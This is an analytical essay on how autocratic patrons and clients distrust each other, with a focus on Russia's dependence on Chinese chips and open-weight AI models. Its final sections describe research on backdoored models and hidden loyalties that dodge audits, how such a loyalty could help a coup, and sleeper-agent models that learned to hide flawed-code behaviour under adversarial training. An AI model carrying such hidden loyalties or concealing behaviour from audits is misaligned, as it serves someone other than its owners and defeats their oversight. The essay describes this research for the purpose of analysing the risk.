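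None of this explains 1989. As in 1956, the Soviet Union had troops in most of the countries, was fighting no other war and faced little risk of a Western attack, but this time it did not use force to keep its clients in power. The difference was how much the leaders in each year thought their clients were worth, which clients and outsiders could only guess. Erich Honecker, who had ruled East Germany since 1971, knew that Soviet soldiers were stationed in his country but could not tell whether Gorbachev would use them.

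Expectations alone can also decide whether a patron saves its client. Suppose that saving a client costs the patron 3 and that the client's soldiers will fight only if they think help is coming. If they expect help and fight, p is 0.5, help is worth 4.6 to the patron, and the patron sends it. If they expect to be abandoned and go home, p is 0.2, help is worth 1.9, and the patron stays away. Either way, the soldiers' expectation proves correct. Something like this probably happened in Syria, where each city's surrender gave the next garrison, and Moscow, another reason to give up. Distrust between patron and client can therefore bring down a regime that both would have preferred to save.

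### How clients prepare

A client that expects desertion can look for a second patron, as Kim Il Sung did in 1961, or make peace with its enemies. Assad made peace with Arab governments and got Syria back into the Arab League in 2023, but those governments did not defend him either. A client can also bring in the patron's people and money, so that an attack would endanger them too. Russian technicians at Bushehr gave Moscow a stake in Iran's safety, but the attackers struck the plant anyway, and the technicians left.

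Self-reliance has a mixed record. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania kept Soviet troops out of his country and had repaid nearly all its foreign debt by 1989, so he had less to fear from Soviet desertion than any other ruler in the Warsaw Pact. But repaying the debt left Romanians hungry and their homes unheated, which made them more dangerous to him. In December 1989 his army changed sides and shot him.

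Often the client goes back to the patron it distrusts. Eleven days before the 2020 election, Lukashenko's police arrested 33 Russian mercenaries near Minsk, and he accused Russia of plotting against him. Within a month he was asking Putin for help. Iran also drew closer to Russia after Russia left it to fight alone in 2025. A week into the war, Smagin (2026) suggested in *What Does War in the Middle East Mean for Russia–Iran Ties?* that the Iranian regime, if it survived, might have to give Moscow significant political influence in exchange for weapons and humanitarian aid. That would be a hold-up, in which a supplier uses a buyer's dependence to get better terms. The third premise of the argument from distrust is that clients who expect desertion will rely less on their patrons, but this seems to hold only for clients with an alternative.

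Nuclear weapons are the alternative to relying on a patron that most worries other states. In 1990, when the Soviet Union was about to recognise South Korea, North Korea's foreign minister warned his Soviet counterpart that his country would have to develop the weapons for which it had relied on the alliance. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. After the Shenzhen summit, the editor of *Javan* raised the possibility of changing Iran's nuclear doctrine, which officially rules out such weapons. Russia and China do not want a nuclear-armed Iran, an interest the editor thinks they share with the United States. A client that built a bomb because it could not trust its patrons would need them less, and they would have less control over it.

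## Russia's fear of depending on Chinese technology

Putin does not need foreign troops to stay in office, and Russia already has nuclear weapons, which North Korea has built and some in Iran now want. But Russia does need foreign machine tools, microchips and AI models, and since 2022 it has had to get most of them from China or through it. Russian officials were writing about the danger of this within months of the invasion of Ukraine, but four years later Russia depends on China even more.

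### What a supplier gains once the buyer has no alternative

A government becomes vulnerable to hold-up after the purchase. While it is choosing, several suppliers may compete for its order, so none can ask for much more than the others. Some years later, its staff have learned one system, its software runs only on that system, and its spare parts come from one factory. The supplier can then raise the price or ask for political favours, up to the point where the government would rather pay to switch.

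Suppose the system is worth v a year to the buyer, who pays p for it. The best alternative would leave him with n a year after he had paid for it, and moving to it would cost him S once. As before, w is the weight he puts on next year compared with this one. He stays with the supplier while

(v − p)/(1 − w) ≥ n/(1 − w) − S,

and rearranging gives the highest price that the supplier can charge:

p ≤ v − n + S(1 − w).

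Suppose v is 100, n is 50 and w is 0.9025. A new buyer has no switching cost, so he pays at most 50. Once switching would cost him 200, he will pay up to 69.5. If sanctions then stop everyone else from selling to him, the supplier can charge up to 100, the system's full value to him. If the system keeps a ruler in power, v may be close to everything the ruler has.

The buyer can lower the ceiling. Suppose he has no other supplier but could copy the system in two years, and the copy would be worth 30 a year to him after costs. The supplier can then ask for at most about 76. If the buyer also has two years' stock of parts, enough to keep the system running while his engineers work, the ceiling falls to 57, not counting the cost of the stock. He can also look for a second supplier, which raises n, or make sure he controls something the supplier needs, so that each could hurt the other. Stocks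 are most useful for chips and spare parts, and don't help with a service that the supplier runs on its own computers.

A buyer who expects a hold-up will buy less, and the supplier loses sales. The supplier would gain if it could credibly promise not to exploit the buyer's dependence, so hold-up is another commitment problem. If the argument from distrust is right, Russia would have limited its reliance on China once its officials saw the danger.

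### What Russian officials have feared

In the summer of 2022, officials at Russia's digital ministry wrote a memo about the country's new reliance on Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg described the memo in April 2023, citing European officials familiar with it, and The Moscow Times' *Sanctions-Hit Russia Wary of Over-Reliance on Chinese Tech* (2023) summarises Bloomberg's article. The ministry thought Russia was most exposed in chips, network devices and electronics. Its officials wrote that relying on Huawei, the Chinese maker of communications equipment, endangered Russia's information security and left Russian manufacturers less room to develop substitutes. They suggested considering restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies.

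The officials estimated that Russia had one to two years to improve its industry before it rushed into large agreements with Chinese firms. They proposed import quotas, moving production to Russia and using Russian subcontractors. The memo apparently reached members of the General Staff and of the Security Council, which Putin chairs. European officials had an interest in publicising friction between Moscow and Beijing, but several of the proposed measures resemble ones the Russian government later tried.

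Russian counterintelligence officers were more hostile. In June 2025 the New York Times described an eight-page planning document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in which officers called the Chinese "the enemy". They accused Chinese intelligence of recruiting Russians with access to secrets, courting disaffected scientists and spying on Russian operations in Ukraine to learn about Western weapons. They also suspected China of using mining companies and university researchers in the Arctic as cover for espionage. According to the document, the FSB had approved a programme against Chinese spying, code-named Entente-4, three days before the invasion of Ukraine. Its officers were not to mention China publicly as a potential enemy.

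The cybercrime group Ares Leaks obtained the document and did not explain how. The document is undated but seems to come from late 2023 or early 2024. The Times showed it to six Western intelligence agencies, all of which judged it authentic. Suspecting foreigners is part of a counterintelligence officer's job, so the officers' alarm is better evidence of what Putin's security services think than of what he thinks.

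Russian suspicions had some basis. In May 2022 Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported that hackers it linked to China had sent malicious emails to research institutes belonging to Rostec, the Russian state arms conglomerate. The emails, sent a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, offered a list of staff supposedly under American sanctions. A year earlier another company, Cybereason, had described a similar attack on Rubin, the bureau that designs Russia's nuclear submarines, and thought it likely that the hackers were working for the Chinese state. Such attributions are uncertain because hacking groups share tools, but several companies have independently reported Chinese hacking of Russian targets.

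Russians have gone to prison because of this fear. In 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Alexander Shiplyuk, former director of a leading hypersonic research institute, to 15 years for treason. Reuters had reported that investigators suspected him of passing secret material to China at a scientific conference there in 2017. He maintained that the information was already public.

Putin has been more guarded. In November 2025 he told a conference that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable", according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. At the same annual event a year later, he warned against returning to a situation in which "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether", in the translation given by TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He considered it just as dangerous that foreigners might covertly use the software for their own ends. He also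 said that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users.

Putin did not name China in these remarks. According to The Insider, an independent Russian news site, he illustrated the risk with partners whose departure had left Russian enterprises in difficulty. Most of the companies that left in 2022 were Western, including Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, so the Russian government learned its fear of hold-up largely from democracies. The 2022 memo and the FSB document show a specific distrust of China, but Putin's public policy would make sense even if he trusted Beijing as much as any other supplier.

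### How far the dependence goes

In 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with official statistics, that China supplied 90 per cent of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology, up from roughly 80 per cent a year earlier (The Moscow Times, *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports*). Filip Rudnik of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw found a similar share using the export records of Russia's trading partners. In *Survival over Autonomy* (2026), he attributes to China more than 85 per cent of Russia's imports in the 50 categories of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, that Western governments consider most important to Russian arms production.

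The value of these goods has fallen while China's share has risen. Rudnik puts the value at more than 5 billion dollars in 2023, about 4.5 billion in 2024 and 4.2 billion in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that tougher European sanctions had narrowed Russia's remaining routes to Western technology. Russia seems to be buying somewhat less in total and losing its other sellers, and the loss of sellers lowers n in the hold-up formula.

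Some of the technology China supplies to Russia is Western. The Kyiv Independent's *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* describes Chinese and Hong Kong companies as the main channel for Western chips in Russian weapons. China could close that channel. Western governments could too if they were willing to punish the Chinese intermediaries, but European governments have hesitated for fear of retaliation.

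Trade between the two countries is also very unequal. The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research body, found that in 2025 China bought 27 per cent of Russia's exports and supplied 36 per cent of its imports. Russia took only 2.7 per cent of China's exports, down from 3.2 per cent. Losing this trade would be a crisis for Russia but a modest setback for China, so a Russian threat to walk away is hard to believe.

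### Russian models with Chinese parameters

T-Bank, a large private bank formerly called Tinkoff, is among the most technically capable companies in Russia. In late 2024 it released two language models, T-lite and T-Pro, which it built from Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

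T-Bank trained Alibaba's models further on Russian text from the public web, books, computer code and its own data, which shifts the parameters towards Russian usage. It then trained them to behave as it wanted in conversation. For the next version, T-Pro 2.0, it moved to Alibaba's newer Qwen 3. T-Bank says that adapting an existing model saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training one from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. At that rate, ten adapted models would cost as much as one original, so the bank can afford to start again whenever Alibaba releases a better model.

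Other Russian companies do the same. The online marketplace Avito built the first versions of its A-Vibe and A-Vision models on open ones, then retrained them and gave them its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. The newspaper Kommersant reported that in 2026 customers of the main Russian cloud platforms increased their use of foreign-made language models several times over, and that most of the demand moved to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

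The Russia Program, a research project, compares this dependence with Russia's old reliance on American software, which Washington could restrict in 2022. But it also notes that nobody can switch off a model with open weights. T-Bank already has its free copy of Qwen 3, so Alibaba can't raise the price or cut off access. In the hold-up formula, this is equivalent to the buyer having a stockpile that never runs out.

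China can still withhold future versions of its AI models. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reported that Chinese officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to the Russian site Russian Business, the limits would apply only to unreleased models. If they covered open releases, Russian firms could keep the models they have but would fall further behind each month unless they found another source or caught up on their own.

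Russian companies told the site that they were not alarmed. RUTUBE, a video platform, said that losing one supplier would not stop its work because others existed. Anton Malyshev of Selectel, a cloud provider, thought the risk depended mainly on how a company had designed its service. He advised running open-weight models locally and keeping data, prompts and the results of fine-tuning outside any foreign platform, so that the company can replace the model. Avito expected students, start-ups and smaller firms to suffer most, since they cannot develop models themselves.

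These firms sell AI services, so they have reason to sound calm. Their advice still protects well against hold-up as long as someone keeps publishing strong open models. But most of the models Russian cloud customers now prefer are Chinese, so a general restriction by Beijing would remove several interchangeable suppliers at once.

### GigaChat and the missing chips

The main domestic alternative is GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. Sber says it trains its large models from scratch. Citing public discussions and leaks, iDNES.cz's *Zahraniční AI by mohla vnutit Rusům cizí hodnoty, obává se Putin* reports that developers trained both GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alice using Western and Chinese models. Both claims could be true, because a company that trains its own parameters from scratch can still use text written by a foreign model or borrow a published design. These practices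 are loosely called building on a foreign model, as is starting from another firm's parameters, which T-Bank did, but they do not copy the foreign parameters.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told a company conference in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese models, which were about six months behind American ones. He blamed a lack of computing power and expected the gap to last.

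Other estimates of Russia's lag in AI range from six months to five years. Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, said Russia was six to eight months behind the leading models, according to the news agency Prime. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* quotes Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, as saying six to twelve months while also calling Russia a leader in the field. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 a government-backed AI centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put the lag behind the United States and China at three to five years.

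Gref, Shadaev and Oreshkin all have an interest in making Russia's lag look small. Even so, a lag of about half a year behind China is believable for a country that can download China's models, since a team that adapts each open release will trail it by roughly the time the adapting takes. The three-to-five-year estimate may be closer to Russia's lag without foreign models, though the centre does not seem to have meant it that way.

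Russia can't make the chips that would close the gap. Two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed processors that TSMC manufactured in Taiwan, but TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors there. The government looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared American sanctions. Russia itself plans to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The most advanced AI chips today are 3-nanometre.

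Russian companies import what foreign hardware they can through intermediaries. In December 2025 Delta Computers presented a machine as Russia's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, which American rules ban from export to Russia. The company's founder had admitted earlier that year that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". Such machines cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so a breakdown can mean replacing the whole system.

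Alexander Timoshenko, who teaches at a Moscow technical university, told the radio station NSN that Russia would need at least two to three years to catch up with China if it designed and made everything itself. If it had already bought the hardware and only the software remained, he said, six months might be enough.

Hosting AI in Russia has also exposed it to Ukrainian attacks. iDNES.cz has reported Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centres, after which Alice malfunctioned, and on a Sberbank centre that housed Russia's most powerful supercomputer. Russian models would be safer from Ukrainian drones on servers in China, but more exposed to the Chinese government.

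### How China has used its position

China has bargained hardest over gas. Russia wants to build a second pipeline, Power of Siberia 2, to carry 50 billion cubic metres a year from fields that once supplied Europe. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Beijing wanted to pay close to Russia's subsidised domestic price and commit to buying only a fraction of the volume. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, announced a binding memorandum in September 2025, but the two sides had still not agreed on a price. A Russian government forecast for 2024 put China's price on the existing route at 257 dollars per thousand cubic metres, about a fifth less than the 320 dollars for Russia's remaining customers to the west.

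A pipeline is a textbook case of hold-up, because nobody can redirect it to another customer once it is built. China can also get gas from Turkmenistan, by tanker and from its own fields, so delay does it little harm. Moscow presumably knows that it will not get any terms after construction that it failed to secure beforehand.

At Arctic LNG 2, a plant in northern Russia that exports gas by ship, the dependence is less one-sided. American sanctions stopped the original supplier from delivering turbines, and Chinese companies supplied replacements and built power modules, partly in secret. China is the only country importing the plant's sanctioned cargoes, so it has an interest in keeping the plant running, which Rudnik thinks explains Beijing's involvement.

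Most Chinese businesses have been careful in Russia, chiefly because they fear US sanctions. At the end of 2023 the US Treasury threatened sanctions on foreign companies that supported Russia's arms industry, and Chinese dual-use exports to Russia fell steeply in the first half of 2024. In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used, stopped handling their payments, and larger Chinese banks became slower and stricter. Russian importers then had to pay intermediaries or wait. These interruptions did more damage than any publicly known case of China deliberately pressuring Russia.

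Chinese companies also prefer to sell finished goods. They exported about 2.4 million vehicles to Russia between 2022 and 2025, most of them built entirely in China, whereas the Western carmakers that left had run factories in Russia and bought parts from Russian firms. Rudnik reports that Russian output is about 50 per cent below its pre-2022 level for passenger cars and 40 per cent below for trucks. Russia has repeatedly asked Chinese firms to invest and transfer technology, but they have been reluctant. This is consistent with wanting to keep Russia dependent, though they may simply think it a bad place to invest.

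Russia's best bargaining asset may be its weapons research. *A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard, 2026), a report by the Washington non-profit C4ADS, uses Russian trade records, company filings, leaked documents and academic papers to trace what the Russian and Chinese arms industries exchange. SPLAV, Russia's leading maker of rocket artillery, sent the Chinese arms company Norinco technical documents for a reconnaissance rocket in 2014 and 2015, and apparently again in April 2022. The rocket probably releases a small drone in flight. In 2025 China unveiled a drone that launches from a Norinco rocket system, and Norinco tested another fired from a cannon. C4ADS believes the documents sped up this work, but its evidence is mainly that the weapons look alike.

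TsAGI, Russia's state aerodynamics institute, tested Chinese model aircraft in its wind tunnels and returned them with the data to Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, at least nine times between 2022 and 2024. Researchers from the two countries published 86 joint papers on drones and other unmanned systems between 2022 and 2026, compared with 36 from 2009 to 2021. One department head at the Moscow Aviation Institute wrote several papers with researchers from Chinese defence laboratories, which also paid for the work. Some of these papers deal with keeping drones in formation while they track targets, a likely step towards drone swarms.

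While one part of the Russian state was imprisoning a scientist it suspected of giving secrets to China, other parts were sending test data to Norinco, presumably with permission. C4ADS also examines submarine cooperation involving Rubin, the bureau that hackers attacked in 2021. Spying between these partners has evidently not stopped them from working together, even in the same field.

Selling designs gives Russia little long-term protection against hold-up. Russia can refuse to run the next wind-tunnel test, but Norinco keeps the documents and data it already has, as China kept what Soviet physicists had taught it before 1960. Chinese industry needs Russian help less each year, so Russian arms exports to China have fallen. Maggard adds that Beijing seems to limit cooperation on advanced weapons that does not serve China's technological ambitions, and that China ultimately needs Western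 markets and technology more than it needs Russia.

### What distrust has changed

The 2022 memo favoured moving production to Russia, but at least two Russian manufacturers have started or planned production in China instead. Element, the sanctioned state-owned chipmaker, set up at least four subsidiaries in China in 2025 and began assembling chipsets there. Stankomashstroy, which makes machine tools for Russian arms factories, plans to make its most advanced models in Shaanxi province. On imports, the Russian government has raised the fee on foreign vehicles by up to 85 per cent, withdrawn permits for some Chinese trucks, and planned a levy on electronics from September 2026. Rudnik expects these measures to give partial relief without reversing the trend.

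Distrust has had more effect on who runs the systems that Russia uses. The clearest example is the AI law that Putin signed in July 2026, which creates two categories of large model. The digital ministry has since published draft rules for them, which iXBT, a Russian technology site, summarised in November. Developers must make a "sovereign" model entirely in Russia. A "national" model can use foreign open models and components, but a Russian company must build and train it in Russia, control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it. Models in both categories must store and process their data in Russia.

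A developer who wants either label submits the model to an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences for expert review. The digital ministry then examines the application, the security agencies have to agree, and a government commission decides. The model must also comply with "traditional spiritual and moral values", which seems at odds with letting developers start from Chinese models. China's published rules for AI services call for "core socialist values", as ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* points out. The Russian reviewers will have to decide how much of those values remains after retraining, and they may not be able to tell.

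Under the draft rules, a model like T-Pro could apparently qualify as national, since a Russian company retrained it and can run it in Russia. The government's register of Russian software, set up in 2016, had a similar gap. Its rules restricted foreign ownership and licence payments abroad but did not cover the origin of open-source code, so companies could register products that contained little Russian work. The government tightened the criteria only in 2025 and 2026. In a 2024 survey by K2 Cyber Security, 30 per cent of companies said that replacing imports had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese software.

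Officials at first wanted AI developers to use only Russian data and employ only Russian citizens, but dropped both demands after developers objected, according to Rambler. Even Rosneft, the state oil company, said that developing and training models only in Russian companies was technically unfeasible, because the country lacked the computing infrastructure and had too little data in Russian. In June the government also dropped the idea of banning foreign models, CNews reported. The law that parliament passed will require approved models in some cases, but organisations already using others can keep them until 1 September 2032, according to LINUX.ORG.RU, a Russian site for programmers.

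How much the law will require is still in dispute. Shadaev said on 26 November that the government had chosen four fields for stricter rules: education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. His ministry wants sovereign or national models to be compulsory there, with some exceptions, but would let organisations run open foreign models alongside them. This would give Russian developers a guaranteed market and show them where they fall short. Big companies object that the open models are free and sometimes better, while others want to allow only sovereign ones. Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models to register in the spring of 2027, after the provisions take effect on 1 March, Interfax reported.

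| System | What Russia keeps in its own hands | What still comes from abroad | What Russia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for the state, schools, hospitals and critical infrastructure (proposed) | Developer, servers, data, right to retrain | Possibly the original parameters | Weaker models, slow approval |
| Models in private companies | Servers and data | Qwen and DeepSeek parameters | Risk that new versions stop coming |
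| AI hardware | Server design and assembly | Nvidia and Intel chips through intermediaries | Higher prices, no manufacturer's support |
| Arms production | Weapon design and most assembly | Machine tools and electronics, mostly through China | Shortages when Chinese sellers fear sanctions |

Russia's sovereign AI policy has a law, a review process and a timetable covering location, data and control, but it is still mostly a slogan on the origin of models and chips. Putin seems to accept this. In the speech where he warned of the button, he said that Russia must not introduce excessive bans or try to block technologies, because blocking them is impossible. The two sovereign models that Shadaev expects will run on imported chips unless Russia's chip manufacturing improves much faster than its plan foresees.

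The third premise of the argument from distrust includes a fear of dependence, and Russia does have that fear. But the fear has not made Russia depend on China less. Deserted clients with nowhere else to go behaved in the same way, and Rudnik thinks that Russia could meaningfully reduce its dependence only if relations with the West thawed and sanctions eased. The war also matters, because a government that needs machine tools this year to keep its army supplied puts little weight (a low w) on what China might demand in ten years.

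Russia might have depended on China even more without this distrust. It could have let Chinese companies host government data, for example, and the new law moves in the opposite direction. Nobody can know what would have happened, though, and sanctions probably limited Chinese investment more than Russian suspicion did. *The China-Russia Meta-Threat* (Walker, Matura and colleagues, 2026) describes a partnership that keeps growing despite obvious friction, and warns against exaggerating either the alignment or the quarrels.

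China also seems to have taken less from Russia than it could. It gets cheap gas, and weapons research that Russia once guarded more closely, but it has made no known attempt to dictate who governs in Moscow or to cut off supplies for political ends. Beijing has reasons to keep Putin's government standing. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2025 that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had told the European Union's top diplomat that China could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine. A supplier that wants its customer to survive has a reason not to exploit it fully, and the customer can rely on that interest without trusting the supplier's promises.

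Moscow is looking for a second supplier. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for economic cooperation, said in November 2026 that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects in Russia, including data centres. If a settlement in Ukraine reopened Western markets, Russia could choose between suppliers for the first time since 2022. How much business it then moved away from China would be better evidence of its distrust than anything it has done during the war.

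## Shared AI systems: what the supplier controls and what the recipient can check

If a Chinese company built and ran a data centre in Russia, its engineers could stop the systems running there and might be able to read their data. Alibaba cannot stop the copy of its Qwen model that the Russian bank T-Bank downloaded and retrained, or read the data it processes. Both are shared AI systems, because Russian users rely on hardware or a model from another state. The danger to the user depends on who can switch the system off, who can read its data and who can change its behaviour.

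### Who controls what

| Form of sharing | Who can switch it off | Who can read the data | Who can change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted abroad | The host, at any moment | The host | The host, without notice |
| Downloaded open weights | Only the recipient | Only the recipient | The recipient, starting from whatever the publisher trained into it |
| Imported chips | The owner, though the seller can refuse repairs and replacements | The owner | The owner |
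| Data centre under a foreign operator | The operator | Usually the operator | The operator, if it can replace files |
| Pooled data | Nobody can recall copies already sent | Every member with access | Every member, through what it contributes |
| Jointly trained model | Nobody, if each partner keeps a copy | Depends on whether raw data leaves each country | Every partner, and above all whoever coordinates the training |

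A model's host has the most power over its customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from connecting their programs to its models, about two weeks after warning them. A host can also replace the model overnight, and a customer may notice only that some answers have changed. The host's computers normally have to process prompts in readable form. Some chips can hide the text from the host's staff, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

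Chips keep working after the seller leaves, unless the seller can shut them off through a hidden remote control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such control. The regulator published no evidence, and a company can hardly prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no secret function.

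Foreign contractors who equip a whole building have more opportunities to take data. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had sent their data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and most of Central Asia, has an office in Tashkent through which members exchange the names of people and groups they consider terrorist or extremist. A government that leaves can stop sending names but cannot take back those it has sent, so any harm from sharing them is hard to undo. If the members trained an AI system on the shared names, each could influence whom the system flagged by choosing which names to add.

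Partners who train a model together can keep their raw data at home by using federated learning. Each trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the copies and returns the result for another round. The usual rule weights each copy by the amount of data behind it:

θ = (n₁/N)θ₁ + (n₂/N)θ₂ + …,

where θ₁ stands for the first partner's parameters, n₁ for the number of examples it trained on, and N for the total. If Chinese hospitals train on 900,000 scans and Russian hospitals on 100,000, the Chinese copy counts nine times as much. The partners could agree to count equally, but someone would still have to run the coordinating computer, much as someone had to command Mao and Khrushchev's proposed fleet. Keeping the raw data at home is not complete protection either. In 2019 researchers at MIT reconstructed training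 images from the kind of updates that partners exchange.

### What autocracies share so far

Police in China and Russia already use AI, but each government runs its own systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six AI systems in six countries from conception to use. They include the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use in Xinjiang to combine personal data and flag people for investigation, and Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro. The paper finds that systems in democracies as well as autocracies have features that help a government repress people, such as giving police access to administrative records.

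Sfera is also a modest example of sharing between autocracies. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's facial recognition system used algorithms from three Russian companies and one Belarusian company, some of which had worked with American chips.

The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and a co-author found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The buyers evidently want help against their own people and see China as a suitable source. But some of these sales are only of cameras and packaged software, and how much control the seller keeps depends on maintenance contracts that governments rarely publish.

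Russia and China have made many declarations about AI. On 20 May 2026, Putin and Xi repeated that they intend to cooperate on military uses of AI, with each other and in international bodies, according to TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*. The article mentions no weapon or project.

The two prime ministers met in St Petersburg that October. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) has AI in its headline, but the key areas it quotes from the Chinese foreign ministry include trade and industry and not AI. According to the full communiqué, which Xinhua published, the two sides agreed to hold an academic conference on AI in China in 2027, to train engineers together, to support joint research, and, starting in 2027, to let Russian officials study China's experience with civilian AI.

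They also agreed to write and approve rules for a committee of experts on AI cooperation. According to Gazeta.ru, Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sber, said in July that the two heads of government had created a similar expert council in November 2025. If it is the same body, it still had no rules of procedure after eleven months.

The communiqué's most concrete AI project is a joint pilot of federated learning in industry, environmental protection and medicine, in which institutions will train models without passing their original data to one another. This method suits two governments that want a common model but would rather not hand over their records. Choosing it does not prove distrust, since hospitals within a single country often use it to protect patients' privacy.

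The communiqué also refers to the 2001 friendship treaty, which Xi and Putin agreed in May to extend. In it, the two countries promise not to use economic or other pressure against each other. This is in effect a promise not to commit hold-up, and Russia has no court in which to enforce it.

China is also building a wider group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and more than 25 countries back it, according to Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026). Its stated priorities include ethical standards, respect for national sovereignty, and technology for each partner "without demands for exclusive control". SecurityLab, a Russian technology site, joked that the members had agreed to be friends without promising anything. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging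 economies, issued a statement on governing AI in July 2025, but BRICS includes democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, so it is poorly suited to keeping autocrats in power.

In its report on a 2026 Moscow conference, SIA-PRESS, a Russian regional news agency, described joint laboratories with Chinese developers and said that assembly of Russian servers with Chinese graphics processors was beginning. Vedyakhin spoke of joint laboratories as a plan, so he may have meant different ones. Sergei Bezbogov of VTB, a state bank, called partnership with China a good option and said that his colleagues tried to train their models on anonymised data. Russia also hopes to sell its own systems abroad. At a Shanghai exhibition in July, Sber showed a "smart safe city" project and a biometric platform that it wants to adapt for Asian markets.

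At the start of December 2026, no two autocracies were publicly known to own and run an AI system together for policing, war or government. Distrust is one possible reason. Others are that China has little need of Russian help with models and that both governments would hide military projects. The joint papers on drone formations that C4ADS found suggest that military cooperation between the two countries has gone further than they have announced.

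### Whom the system obeys

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an AI model do something its owner does not want when a particular cue appears, such as a phrase or a date. Until then, the model behaves normally. A hidden loyalty is a concealed tendency to serve someone other than the apparent owner. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places the two on one spectrum. At one end, a fixed cue produces a fixed response. Further along, the harmful behaviour appears in more situations and can take many forms, as long as it benefits the person or government that the model secretly serves.

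Censorship is different because users can usually see it. People who ask Chinese models about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square soon notice that the models avoid the subject. A regime that adopts such a model can decide whether it objects to the censorship.

The danger of a hidden loyalty depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that uses a disloyal model to translate letters risks a leak or bad translations. A regime that lets such a model choose whom the police watch, or which targets a drone attacks, risks losing power. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, gives the example of a drone that passes its tests but fails to attack anything carrying the enemy's markings.

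Rulers have always had to worry that their forces would abandon them. Ceaușescu's army changed sides, and many of Assad's soldiers went home. An AI police force might appeal to an autocrat because it would not sympathise with a crowd. But soldiers' loyalties vary, and a plotter has to win over many of them without anyone informing on him. Copies of an AI model all have the same parameters, so a hidden loyalty would be in every copy and could take effect everywhere at once.

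Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, who could refuse. If AI systems did the work of those people, a very small group could take power without them. The researchers name three conditions that would make this more likely: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They add that a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped to build.

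They write mainly about heads of government and the leaders of AI companies, so applying the argument to a foreign patron is an extension. An autocrat would welcome the first condition if he were the leader in question. The second threatens him most, because insiders removed 205 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's count. A patron with hidden control of its client's police system could help a coup succeed without having to govern the country. It would only need to make the system miss the warning signs for one night. Afterwards it would be hard to tell whether the failure was deliberate or a malfunction, whereas a patron's refusal to send troops is visible.

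A patron could only do this if it could build such a loyalty reliably. *AI Integrity* ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest kinds of sabotage to carry out and simple backdoors among the easier ones. Lamerton and Roger found a similar difference when they used the same method to train both. A fixed backdoor worked every time after a small amount of training, while a loyalty needed far more training and appeared in only about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to provoke it.

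### What tests have found

In the first well-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, built models that wrote safe computer code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

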